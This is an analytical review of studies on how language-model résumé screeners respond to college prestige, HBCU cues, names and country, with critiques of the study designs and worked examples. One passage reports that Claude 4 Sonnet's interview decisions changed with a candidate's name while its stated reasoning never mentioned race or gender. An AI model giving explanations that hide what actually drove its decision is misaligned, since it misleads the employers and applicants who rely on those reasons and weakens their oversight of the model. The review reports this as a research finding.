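The researchers describe the colleges in each pair as broadly comparable in academic standing. But Georgetown and Emory are considerably more selective than Howard and Morehouse, so the experiment does not hold prestige constant. An ordinary preference for prestige would have favoured Georgetown and Emory, so it might have hidden part of a preference for HBCUs but can't have produced one. A model could still appear to prefer HBCUs if it gave extra credit to candidates from less selective colleges, perhaps on the theory that they had fewer advantages. Adding a less selective, predominantly white college in each city would test for this.

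Morehouse also complicates the comparison because it is a men's college, while the other three admit both sexes. In the name test, Mistral favoured women over men by an average of 6.8 points. If it treated Morehouse candidates as men, that would have lowered their interview rate and made the HBCU gap smaller than it would have been with two mixed colleges. The comparison between Howard and Georgetown avoids this problem, but Karvonen and Marks combine the two pairs in their results, so readers can't tell whether both HBCUs gained or only one did.

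Because each side has only two colleges, the results may also reflect something peculiar to one of them. Howard is probably the best-known HBCU, and a model might respond differently to a small public HBCU that appears less often in its training text.

The added line also makes the résumés less like ordinary ones. It names an alumni network rather than a degree, and the researchers don't say that they removed the colleges already listed, so some candidates may have belonged to the alumni network of a college missing from their education section. A model could also treat active membership in an HBCU network as evidence of community work, and favour that rather than the college or the candidate's race.

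### A marked college and an unmarked one

Even if the models responded to race, the experiment may not have compared Black candidates with white ones. A reader can infer a lot about a candidate's race from "Howard" but very little from "Georgetown", as the national enrolment figures in the opening section show.

Keita and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they asked four language models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) to identify the race of invented candidates. They used 504 of the résumé versions from their main experiment, 42 for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The models had to choose one of the six groups or answer that they could not tell. Each model saw every version twice, once as a full profile and once as only a title and name, such as "Mrs. Nancy Wright".

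With the full profile, the models identified the intended group in at least 98.5% of answers for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates. The share was 48% for Native American candidates and 8% for white candidates. For white candidates, 87% of the answers were "cannot tell".

| Intended race | Identified from full profile | Identified from title and name |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 98.5% | 45.8% |
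| White | 7.7% | 30.4% |

The extra details in the full profile made Black candidates much easier to identify and white candidates harder to identify. The Black candidates' profiles mention the National Society of Black Engineers, HBCU-related programmes and volunteering in Black communities. The white candidates' profiles contain blander details, such as an unnamed university's alumni network, which the models apparently treated as describing an ordinary candidate of no particular race.

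The white profiles name no college, so the check does not show how the models would classify a Georgetown or Emory candidate. The Black profiles contain the word "Black" more than once, which made them easy to identify, so the result is weak evidence of whether the models could identify them from "Howard" alone. But if a university alumni network doesn't signal that a candidate is white, a Georgetown alumni network probably signals it only weakly.

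Karvonen and Marks label the Georgetown and Emory candidates "White" in their tables. If those colleges don't clearly signal race, the gap is better described as one between candidates who appear to be Black and candidates whose race is unclear. That could explain why the college gap was about a third smaller than the name gap in Mistral and both Gemma-3 models, since names such as Tamika and Todd signal both candidates' race.

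The effects of the edit only partly fit this explanation. If Georgetown and Emory were already near the neutral midpoint, the edit should mostly have changed the interview rate for HBCU candidates. In Mistral, that rate fell by 11 points, while the rate for Georgetown and Emory candidates fell by only 2.4. Gemma-2 showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. But in the two Gemma-3 models, the Georgetown and Emory rate rose more than the HBCU rate.

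Researchers could avoid the problem by adding a version with no college line as a neutral baseline and comparing the HBCU and the white institution each with it.

### Explanations that never mention race

An employer who asks the model for its reasons may not detect a preference like this. Karvonen and Marks examined more than 1,000 written explanations from commercial models, drawn from experiments that signalled race and gender with names and from conditions where the decisions showed a clear bias. Keyword searches and a second reading by GPT-4o found no explanation that mentioned race or gender as a factor.

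In a closer test of Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason at length before answering, the model selected Black and female candidates for interviews at a rate 10 to 11 percentage points higher in the chosen setting. Its decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns on 63 résumés, and again there was no acknowledgment of race or gender in its reasoning.

The researchers print one such pair, for the résumé of a military IT specialist with an engineering degree and about twenty years of experience. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model called the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it cited the lack of recent experience at a technology company and recommended rejection. Either judgement would seem reasonable to a manager who saw only that one, so the bias appears only when someone compares the two.

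The study's check of hidden reasoning covered only names, and only in commercial models, although the abstract mentions it in the same sentence as the college cues. The open models in the college test apparently answered just yes or no, so there was no reasoning to examine. A model that had to explain its answer might well mention Howard, since an alumni network is a legitimate thing to find on a résumé. A reader would still have to work out whether the answer depended on the network or on what Howard suggested about the candidate's race.

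Asking a model for reasons can also change its decisions. With Meta's description, the commercial models' racial gaps were smaller when the prompt required an explanation before the decision. The gaps for Claude and Gemini grew again when the prompt added that only about the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. An employer that tests a screener with explanations on therefore can't assume that the result still holds after turning them off to save money.

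### Why name studies disagree about direction

Karvonen and Marks found a preference for Black candidates whenever the bias was substantial, but other researchers have found the reverse. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. In a large collection of web text, the white names were about five and a half times as common as the Black men's names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names instead, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

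The same thing could happen with colleges. Georgetown probably appears in training text far more often than Morehouse, and a similarity ranker might score the two differently for that reason alone. Karvonen and Marks did not match their colleges on frequency. Their models answered a question instead of measuring similarity, so the size and direction of any such effect are hard to guess.

In *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), An and colleagues report their experiment in which five language models scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points above white men, white women 0.22 above, and Black men 0.30 below. Averaged over both sexes, its scores for Black and white candidates differed by less than a tenth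 of a point.

Combining results for men and women can therefore hide opposite racial effects. This doesn't fully reconcile the studies, because Karvonen and Marks also combined the sexes and still found a clear preference for Black names in GPT-4o, one of the models An and colleagues tested. Differences in the prompts may explain the remaining disagreement. An and colleagues asked for a score, while Karvonen and Marks asked for a decision and added a company description that greatly increased the gap.

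An employer can't infer from any of these studies whether its own screener favours or penalises HBCU candidates, and either could bring legal risks. The pattern An and colleagues found also matters when choosing colleges for a test. A model that treated colleges as GPT-3.5 Turbo treated names would favour Spelman graduates and mark down Morehouse graduates, so an average over the two would show almost no effect.

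## Separating prestige from name and country

The Ivy–HBCU comparison by Iso and colleagues changes race along with prestige, so it can't show whether language models reward prestige itself. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, by Maikel Leyva-Vázquez and Florentin Smarandache, comes closer by keeping the candidate's credentials the same and varying the university's standing separately from its country and the candidate's name. The four models tested gave MIT candidates about 0.3 points out of 10 more than otherwise identical candidates from a little-known university in the same state, but hardly distinguished among the other universities. These results are decent evidence that the models favour one very famous name, but only weak evidence that they rank colleges by prestige in general.

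### Three names and four universities

The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. Each scored candidates from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios, six in each of five fields: graduate scholarships, jobs for research scientists, business loans, health research grants and public policy proposals. The prompt contained no warning about bias.

In Study 1, every scenario had twelve versions, pairing each of three names (John Smith, Juan Carlos Rodriguez and Omar Al-Hassan) with each of four universities. This produced 1,440 scores across the four models, and two more studies of the same size brought the total to 4,320.

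| University | Band in the QS world ranking | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Top 100 | 7.761 |
| University of Chile | 101–400 | 7.572 |
| National University of Colombia | 401–800 | 7.583 |
| University of Guayaquil, Ecuador | Unranked | 7.464 |

MIT candidates scored 0.297 points higher than Guayaquil candidates, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.175 to 0.422. Nearly two-thirds of that gap is between MIT and the University of Chile. The Chilean and Colombian universities scored almost the same, although QS puts them in different bands. MIT is also the only U.S. university of the four, so Study 1 can't separate the effect of its prestige from that of its country.

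Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache add that the models scored Guayaquil candidates less consistently from one scenario to the next, but their figures show this for only two of the four models. GPT-4o-mini was about equally consistent for both universities, and Gemini was more consistent for Guayaquil.

### Prestige and country in one design

Study 2 used four universities, one prestigious and one obscure from each of the United States and Latin America. UNAM is the National Autonomous University of Mexico. Framingham State is a public university in Massachusetts, and both it and MIT are a short drive from Boston.

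| | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| High prestige | MIT: 7.758 | UNAM: 7.525 |
| Low prestige | Framingham State: 7.467 | Guayaquil: 7.447 |

The prestige effect is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row. The country effect is the average of the left column minus the average of the right one:

$$\text{prestige} = \frac{(7.758 + 7.525) - (7.467 + 7.447)}{2} \approx 0.185$$

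$$\text{country} = \frac{(7.758 + 7.467) - (7.525 + 7.447)}{2} \approx 0.126$$

Both effects are statistically significant, but the data don't establish Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's conclusion that prestige matters 1.5 times as much as country. Subtracting the second formula from the first cancels out MIT and Guayaquil, leaving only UNAM minus Framingham State. That difference is 0.058 points, with a confidence interval from −0.072 to 0.186, so the two effects could easily be equal.

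The four averages also fit a simpler explanation, that the models gave MIT a bonus and treated the other three universities alike. MIT is 0.29 points ahead of Framingham State, but UNAM is only 0.08 ahead of Guayaquil. MIT is 0.23 ahead of UNAM, while Framingham State is only 0.02 ahead of Guayaquil. Half of an MIT bonus would show up as a prestige effect and half as a country effect. MIT's average is 0.278 above the mean of the other three, which would produce effects of 0.139 each, not far from the reported 0.185 and 0.126.

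The comparison between MIT and Framingham State is the most useful one in the study because both are in the United States, so country can't explain the difference. All four models favoured MIT, by 0.21 (GPT-4o-mini) to 0.40 points (Claude Haiku 4.5). But with only one university in each cell, the effect of prestige can't be separated from that of anything else particular to MIT, such as its strength in science and engineering. Adding Yale or Georgetown would have helped to separate them.

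### The hiring scenarios

In the hiring scenarios alone, the country effect was 0.187 points (interval 0.062 to 0.312), slightly larger than the prestige effect of 0.160 (0.035 to 0.292). By the same subtraction as before, Framingham State candidates scored 0.027 points above UNAM candidates, which is practically a tie. Each university had only 72 hiring scores, from six scenarios, and confidence intervals based on so few scenarios tend to be too narrow. So both effects are probably real in hiring, but the study doesn't show which is bigger.

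The country effect may be the more serious legal problem for an American employer, since Title VII covers national origin and most people with a degree from a Mexican university are presumably Mexican. The scenarios also gave each university's city, so the models may have been responding to location. A model might, for example, treat a candidate in Guayaquil as needing a visa.

All the jobs were for research scientists. An employer has a better reason to care about the university when hiring a research scientist than when hiring an accountant, because research scientists learn laboratory methods from the people they study under.

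Larger models may not have the same country preference. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share a paper, dataset or CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from the Global South, mostly when their countries were poorer. Two small models, one of them Llama 3.1 8B, favoured the Global North. This task differs from hiring, but the prestige study tested only four models, all small or cheap, and nobody appears to have repeated its two-by-two design with larger ones.

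### A paper in Nature

Study 3 gave each candidate a publication, either in *Nature* or in *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning* (NCML), a little-known open-access journal. The candidates came from MIT or Guayaquil.

| | Paper in *Nature* | Paper in NCML |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | 7.971 | 6.225 |
| Guayaquil | 7.822 | 5.694 |
| Gap between the universities | 0.149 | 0.531 |

The journal made an average difference of 1.937 points to a candidate's score, 5.7 times the university's 0.341. A Guayaquil candidate with a *Nature* paper scored 1.6 points higher than an MIT candidate with an NCML paper. The ratio varied a lot between models; it was about 13 in GPT-4o-mini but only 2 in Llama.

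The university mattered least for candidates with a *Nature* paper. A sensible employer would also give it less weight in that case, because a paper that passed a hard review is better evidence about a candidate than an admissions decision. Another possible explanation, which the researchers point out, is that MIT candidates with a *Nature* paper already scored close to 8, and the models may tend not to give much higher scores.

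More evidence didn't always make the university matter less, however. In Study 2, the gap between MIT and Guayaquil was 0.311 points when no journal was named. A *Nature* paper roughly halved the gap, but an NCML paper widened it. The models may score a weak publication more leniently when the candidate is from MIT. An odder possible explanation is that Leyva-Vázquez edits NCML and is affiliated with the University of Guayaquil, as the paper discloses. A model that had picked up this connection might discount a Guayaquil candidate's NCML paper as an in-house publication.

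*Nature* is itself a prestigious name, so Study 3 partly compares one kind of prestige with another. A better test for ordinary hiring would use evidence such as a work sample or relevant experience. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Gemini 2.0 Flash in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. They paired 10,800 invented profiles of freelance software developers with 16 project descriptions and asked the model to rate the probability of hiring on a ten-point scale. Too little experience, or no record on the freelancing platform, lowered the ratings most. Having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's made very little difference when the model could also see skills, experience and client ratings. They didn't vary the name of the college, but it may also matter little when the model has that information.

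### The null result on names

Study 1 found no significant effect of the candidate's name. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache infer that training has "successfully eliminated measurable name-based discrimination" from these models, but this claim is much stronger than the result supports.

John Smith had the lowest average score in all four models. Omar Al-Hassan scored 0.094 points higher than Smith overall, with a confidence interval from −0.015 to 0.204. The interval includes both zero and 0.185, the size of the prestige effect in Study 2, so the data can't rule out a name effect as large as the one the researchers regard as important. Studies 2 and 3 used the same three names, so the researchers could have tested names on three times as many scores, but they report name results only for Study 1.

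The study also has only one name per group. All the names are men's, and none suggests a Black American. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used 24,024 pairs of profiles per model and included three of the same four models. All three significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.61 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 0.70 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.01 for Llama 3.1 8B. An experiment with a few hundred scores per name would not detect effects as small as the first two.

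Names can also affect salary estimates. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for matched résumés, and every model gave the men's versions higher estimates, by 1% to 3% on average. Part of the gap came from descriptions the researchers had added, such as "decisive" and "empathetic". When the descriptions were identical, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested in the role of an ordinary recruiter. Education was the same in every version, so the study didn't measure the effect of prestige, but it shows that a screener that passes one test for name bias can still fail another.

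### When 0.2 points decides an interview

A difference of 0.2 points out of 10 sounds negligible. Whether it is depends on how many candidates lie just below the cut-off. If a screener adds a bonus δ to the scores of college A's graduates, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least *c*, the bonus changes the outcome only for those who would otherwise have fallen short by δ or less:

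$$\text{interview-rate gap} = P(c - \delta \le s < c)$$

Here *s* is the score without the bonus, and graduates of the two colleges are otherwise equally good.

In an invented example, 100 graduates of college A and 100 of college B apply for a job, and the employer has 20 interview places. The table shows two possible applicant pools. In each, the two colleges' graduates have the same spread of scores before any bonus.

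| Score before the bonus (all numbers invented) | Crowded pool: applicants from each college | Spread-out pool: applicants from each college |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 or higher | 6 | 9 |
| 8.0 | 4 | 1 |
| 7.9 | 4 | 1 |
| 7.8 | 6 | 1 |
| 7.7 or lower | 80 | 88 |

Without a bonus, the cut-off is 8.0 in both pools and each college gets 10 interviews. If the screener gives A's graduates an extra 0.2 points, more than 20 people reach 8.0, so the employer raises the cut-off to 8.1 to get back to 20. In the spread-out pool, A then gets 11 interviews and B gets 9. In the crowded pool, A gets 14 and B gets 6.

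B's interview rate is then 0.82 times A's in the spread-out pool and 0.43 times A's in the crowded one. If the two colleges also divided the applicants by race, the same 0.2-point difference would satisfy the four-fifths rule in the spread-out pool but fall far short of it in the crowded one.

Real pools could resemble either. Hoffmann and colleagues' scores averaged 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1.3. If scores follow a bell curve with that spread and the cut-off admits 20% of applicants, a bonus of 0.2 raises the pass rate to 24.6%. If the standard deviation is only 0.5, the bonus raises it to 32.9%. Hoffmann and colleagues deliberately made their candidates very different from one another. Applicants who have already passed a filter for degree and experience are probably much more alike, so 32.9% may be more realistic when an employer picks its shortlist.

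The published averages suggest that these four models gave whole-number scores. If so, an average bonus of 0.2 points could create a gap of up to 20 percentage points in pass rates at a single cut-off.

A model can have a preference that shows only when it can't approve everyone. AlDahoul and colleagues first gave their models one request at a time, and every model approved every request. The regional preferences appeared only when a model had to choose between two people.

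### Prestige in other recent tests

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied peer review, not hiring, but used a better set of universities. It paired Harvard with Bridgewater State and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus, so that both universities in each pair were in the same state. GPT-4o-mini judged ten scientific papers tens of thousands of times under different authors' names and affiliations. A less prestigious university lowered the score by 1.0% when the model acted as an editor and by 0.6% when it acted as a reviewer. It also raised the rate at which the model, as a reviewer, recommended rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%.

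The editor's score drops by at most 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, about half the advantage the same model gave MIT over Framingham State. The effect may be smaller because the model had a whole paper to judge, while the MIT comparison used a short scenario. All ten papers had already appeared in a leading journal, so few were close to rejection, and Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline work.

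Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested eleven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with a method called ICE-Guard, which presents the same case twice with one supposedly irrelevant detail changed and counts how often the decision flips. In hiring, replacing a prestigious credential with an ordinary one (such as MIT with "State University") flipped 10.9% of decisions, with a confidence interval from 6.4% to 18.1%. Changing names or other demographic details flipped 2.7%. Each kind of change was tested on about 110 pairs, so these rates represent 12 flips for credentials and 3 for demographic details.

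Some flips are noise. Trivial edits, such as swapping "significant" for "substantial", flipped about 5% of decisions across the ten fields studied. The prestige result is above that level, but the name result is, strangely, below it, so 5% may overstate the noise in hiring.

A flip also counts whether it favors the more prestigious credential or the less prestigious one, so the 10.9% rate shows that models reacted to the credential, not that they preferred prestige. The swaps covered expert qualifications as well as universities. The 10.9% is also a poor guide to any particular model, because the prestige rate across all ten fields ranged from 1% for GPT-OSS-120B and 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

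Basu and Chakraborty also tried a remedy in which the model only extracts facts, such as years of experience, skills, education and fit with the role, and a fixed rule makes the decision. In hiring, the flips fell to zero. That is encouraging, but a rule that rejected everyone would also produce no flips, and Basu and Chakraborty didn't report whether their rule picked good candidates. For GPT-5.2, however, the flip rate across all fields rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model extracted facts inconsistently.

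### Invented employees are a different test

An early experiment of a different kind produced a much larger figure for prestige bias. Ranjan and Gupta (2024), in *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, asked GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet to invent 432 employees of Microsoft, Meta and Google. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley or Harvard appeared 72.45% of the time, compared with 8.56% for the companies' real staff on LinkedIn.

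The first figure counts mentions rather than people, so an invented employee with three degrees could be counted three times, which is how GPT-3.5's rate could reach 116.67%. The second mostly reflects junior staff, who are far more numerous, whereas the invented employees were split equally among junior, middle and senior levels. The LinkedIn rates for those levels were 6.96%, 16.58% and 22.87%, which average about 15%. Against that average, the models overstated the four universities' share by a factor of nearly five, rather than the eight or more implied by the headline figures.

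Even a correct version of this number wouldn't measure bias in screening. Inventing an employee requires a model to guess a college from the job, while screening requires it to judge a candidate from the college and everything else on the résumé. Suppose that 10% of a company's engineers went to Stanford and no other college supplied more than 5%. A model that always gave the most likely answer would say that every invented engineer went to Stanford, even if its estimates of the shares were accurate and it gave Stanford no credit when scoring real résumés.

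Howell and colleagues ran both kinds of test. When they had an OpenAI model invent academics' CVs, it gave tenure (a permanent post) to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women. In the peer review experiment, which used a related OpenAI model, an author's sex changed the average outcome by 0.3% or less. The comparison is imperfect because the models differed, but it suggests that a strong association in the people a model invents need not carry over to its scores.

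The persona results matter more if a recruiter asks a model to describe the ideal candidate and then searches for people who match, because the recruiter would then be looking for candidates from the schools the model guessed a typical employee attended.

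## Testing whether a college counts as a qualification or a proxy

Swapping one college for another shows how strongly a screener reacts to the college's name, but not how much of the gap between two groups of real applicants comes from that reaction. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) address this in *PopResume* by splitting the effect of a candidate's sex or race on a score into a part that runs through qualifications, a part through proxies such as the candidate's name, and a direct part. They used fictional colleges, so their results don't measure prestige. Anyone who extends the method to real colleges has to decide whether a college is a qualification or a proxy, and that decision can reverse the conclusion about whether the screener is fair.

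### Dividing a gap into paths

Suppose a screening model gives men higher scores than women on average. The men may have more experience, or the model may give higher scores to applicants with men's names. To separate these explanations, Yu and colleagues estimate what the men would have scored with the women's qualifications, with the women's proxies (such as names), and with both.

Let *F* be the women's average score, and *M*(*b*, *r*) the average score of men whose qualifications follow pattern *b* and whose proxies follow pattern *r*. A 1 stands for the pattern found among men and a 0 for the pattern found among women. *M*(1, 1) is then the men's actual average, and *M*(0, 0) is what men would average with women's qualifications and women's names. After adjusting for age and race, the total gap is *M*(1, 1) − *F*, and it has three parts:

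$$\text{direct} = M(0,0) - F$$

$$\text{qualifications} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[M(1,0) - M(0,0)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[M(1,1) - M(0,1)\bigr]$$

$$\text{proxies} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[M(0,1) - M(0,0)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[M(1,1) - M(1,0)\bigr]$$

The method averages because qualifications may be worth more with one kind of name than with another. In an invented example, *F* is 70, *M*(0, 0) is 70.5, *M*(1, 0) is 72, *M*(0, 1) is 71 and *M*(1, 1) is 73. The men's qualifications add 1.5 points with a woman's name and 2 points with a man's. The method therefore assigns 1.75 points to qualifications, 0.75 to proxies and 0.5 to the direct path, for a total gap of 3.

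Yu and colleagues think the qualifications part may be defensible as a business necessity. They call the proxies part "redlining", after the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, and consider it unlawful.

### What the 120 cases contain

The calculation requires résumés for which sex, race, qualifications and proxies are all known and are related as they are in the population. Real résumé collections rarely record race, and experiments that assign names at random break these relationships. Yu and colleagues therefore built 60,884 artificial résumés from US statistics. They took combinations of sex, race, age, state and education level from a census survey of employed people aged 18 to 44, estimated years of experience from a second survey, and drew names from Social Security and census records. The résumés cover nurses, school teachers, software developers, accountants and construction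 labourers.

Yu and colleagues treat education level and years of experience as qualifications, and name and state as proxies. They accept that other classifications are possible, and both groupings are open to dispute. An employer may have good reasons to prefer local candidates. *Griggs* was about an education requirement, so counting education as a qualification assumes something that an employer might have to prove. The colleges are drawn at random from a list of invented names for each degree level, so they are unrelated to race or sex, and no model could have learned anything about their standing.

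Four models read the résumés as text and four read them as images, with and without a photo of the candidate. Each gave a score from 0 to 100. Five occupations, three formats, two protected traits and four models per format make 120 cases, and one case can fit more than one of these patterns:

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Qualifications and proxies both had a significant effect | 53 of 120 |
| Only qualifications did | 6 of 120 |
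| Only proxies did | 6 of 120 |
| The direct effect cancelled out the combined effect of the other two | 6 of 120 |
| Direct effect, although the résumé showed neither sex nor race | 49 of 80 |

In GPT-4o-mini's scores for accountants, white candidates scored only 0.12 points higher than the others, which could be chance. But they gained 1.22 points through qualifications and lost 1.12 through proxies. An auditor who looked only at the total difference would have missed that the model apparently gave lower scores for names or states associated with white candidates.

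This case isn't among the six cancellations in the table, because the table only counts cases where the direct effect offsets the other two effects combined. The effects through qualifications and proxies had opposite signs in 38 of the 53 mixed cases. Counting both kinds of cancellation, opposing effects left no significant total gap in 13 of the 120 cases.

Some of these cancellations may not be real. The total gap is easy to estimate precisely, and the parts must add up to it, so overestimating one part means underestimating another, which makes their effects appear to oppose each other. The risk is greatest for sex, because a first name nearly determines it and the data contain few men with women's names. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's text scores for accountants, the method estimates that men have a direct advantage of 5.3 points and a disadvantage of 6.2 points through proxies, although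 the total gap was only 1.1 points.

The 49 direct effects are also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues take them to mean that the models inferred a candidate's sex or race and used it. But a model's output can depend only on what is on the résumé, and the effect of a name should be counted in the proxy part. The direct effects more likely come from simplified estimates, which sort first names into broad types and education into three levels, so any effect of finer differences is counted as direct. Photos are a clearer example of a direct effect. When InternVL2-8B was given photos of construction labourers, the men's advantage rose from 0.1 to 7.2 points.

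Chance could also explain some of the rarer patterns, since 120 tests at the usual threshold would produce about six false positives for each path, but it can't explain 53 mixed cases. Most of the effects are small, though, often less than a point out of 100.

### Where to put the college

To extend the method, an auditor would use real colleges and treat the college as a separate path. Suppose that a screener scores white applicants 3 points higher than Black applicants. Among applicants with the same level of degree and experience, 40% of the white ones and 10% of the Black ones attended a college on some list of prestigious institutions, and the screener gives those graduates 5 extra points. The part of the gap that runs through the college is then

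$$(0.40 - 0.10) \times 5 = 1.5 \text{ points}$$

Of the other 1.5 points, 1.0 runs through degree level and experience and 0.5 through names and addresses. The verdict depends on how the auditor classifies the college:

| Treatment of the college (all numbers invented) | Points through qualifications | Points through proxies |
|---|---|---|
| As a qualification | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| As a proxy | 1.0 | 2.0 |
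| Only the part that predicts performance is a qualification | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The screener and the applicants are the same in every row. In the top row, the employer can attribute five-sixths of the gap to qualifications, but in the middle row, two-thirds of the gap is suspect.

Employers who value prestige argue that the college is a qualification because a selective college has tested its students and may have taught them well. This argument is more persuasive for a research scientist than for a sales trainee.

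A college can be considered a proxy because of who attends it. Children from the richest families hold far more Ivy-Plus places than their test scores would predict, and names like Howard and Smith indicate race or sex much more reliably than skill. If an address is a proxy because of who lives there, it is hard to see why a college isn't one too. But a difference between groups isn't enough to make something a proxy, since experience also differs between groups and nobody would remove it from a résumé for that reason alone.

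The bottom row of the table treats only the part of the bonus that job performance justifies as a qualification. Suppose the employer's records show that graduates of the listed colleges outperform otherwise similar colleagues by enough to justify a bonus of 2 points rather than 5. Then 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 points count as a qualification and the other 0.9 do not. This is the best of the three approaches because it uses the added information in the college's name without letting the employer count the rest of the bonus as merit.

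But this calculation needs data that many employers lack. A firm that has hired from twenty colleges can't estimate how graduates of other colleges would have performed. Performance reviews may also be biased. If managers underrate Black staff, an HBCU degree will predict worse reviews, and the managers' prejudice will look like a fact about the college. Measuring output directly would help, as would comparing graduates of different colleges within the same racial group. An employer without such evidence has no basis for counting any of the 1.5 points as a qualification.

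The average effect along a path can also hide what happens to particular graduates. Suppose the same screener also gives 5 extra points to HBCU graduates, who make up 30% of the Black applicants. If 40% of each group then receives the bonus, the effect along the college path falls to zero, even though the other 60% of Black applicants score the same as before.

The method barely works for women's colleges. If 1% of female applicants attended one and the screener took 5 points off each of their scores, the penalty would add only 0.05 points to the average gap between men and women. There would also be almost no men with Smith degrees to compare them with. A counterfactual résumé test is much better at detecting that penalty.

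### What still leaks from an anonymised résumé

An employer could avoid having to decide whether a college is a qualification or a proxy by removing its name before the résumé goes to the screener. Unlike editing a model's activations, this works with commercial screeners. The employer should replace the name with a phrase such as "an accredited university" so that the software doesn't treat the gap as a missing degree.

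But removing one signal leaves the others. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied how much demographic information remains in anonymised résumés in Singapore. They wrote 100 résumés for real job advertisements that did not require a particular language. They then made 40 versions of each, keeping the job-related content the same but adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian).

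Eighteen language models identified the intended ethnicity and sex almost perfectly. The next table shows Gemini 3 Flash's F1 scores as the researchers varied the number of details. An F1 score combines two kinds of accuracy and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier. A model that always named the same ethnic group would get 0.10.

| Details on the résumé | Ethnicity | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.13 | 0.47 |
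| Languages | about 0.97 or higher | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97 or higher | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97 or higher | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

A single line about languages was enough to identify ethnicity, while identifying sex took several weaker clues. The 32 volunteers who read some of the résumés were just as good at this, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for sex once they had seen all the details.

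The added details also changed the outcomes. When the models scored each résumé separately, all 41 versions for a job, including the one with no added details, should have tied for the top score. But the average group had a top-scoring résumé in only about 30% of jobs. The gap between the most and least successful groups averaged 6 percentage points. So the models reacted strongly to the added details, but most of that reaction had little to do with the candidate's group. The group differences were still fairly consistent. Résumés suggesting Chinese men ranked highest most often, and those suggesting Malay and Indian candidates tended to rank lowest. Asking the models for a short explanation before the score didn't reliably reduce the gaps.

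An employer might reasonably value some of these details, such as membership of a robotics club, so Tan and colleagues ran a test in which only the stated language differed. The Chinese version won most often in all four models.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much ordinary résumés reveal, because the researchers chose stereotypical details, such as volunteering at a mosque or playing in a Malay drum ensemble. They also didn't vary colleges. But a Spelman graduate's résumé may well mention a historically Black sorority, a course on Black women writers and an internship in Atlanta, and deleting "Spelman" would leave all three. Parasurama and Sedoc had the same problem when they tried to remove signs of sex from American résumés.

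Redacting the college name is therefore more effective against a prestige effect than against racial or sex bias. Many other details on a résumé may still show that an applicant is a Black woman, while few show as directly that she went to Princeton.

### University-blind hiring in South Korea

The best evidence on hiding colleges from employers comes from South Korea, where human recruiters had long favoured Seoul National, Korea and Yonsei, three universities in Seoul known together as SKY. In 2017 the government told public employers to stop asking applicants for photos, family background and the names of their schools. The order applied immediately to 332 public institutions and a month later to another 149 under local governments, according to Jung's *Korea begins 'blind hiring' for all public jobs*.

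Cho (2026), in *Should academic info be excluded in the hiring process?*, gives the results for 223 public institutions and state-owned companies:

| Share of new hires | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| SKY graduates | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| Graduates of universities outside the Seoul region | 43.7% | 53.1% |
| Women | 34% | 39% |

A government agency's survey points the same way. The number of universities represented among new hires, presumably per institution, rose from 10.3 to 13.1, according to a column in favour of the policy, The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Government Advocates Fairness Yet Abolishes Blind Recruitment?*

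The SKY share fell by a third after the policy, but the government introduced regional hiring quotas at about the same time, and the quotas seem to explain much of the change. Universities outside the Seoul region gained 9.4 percentage points and SKY lost only 2.7, so at least 6.7 points must have come from other universities in the Seoul region, most of which are far less prestigious than SKY. A quota for regional graduates would produce that pattern whether or not recruiters could see the applicant's university.

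The effect may not have lasted either. Cho describes a 2023 study by the Korea Research Institute for Vocational Education and Training, which found that academic background mattered less in public hiring immediately after the change but then fluctuated without steadily declining. The researchers suspected that employers had learned to infer applicants' backgrounds in other ways. A language model could make such inferences from the start.

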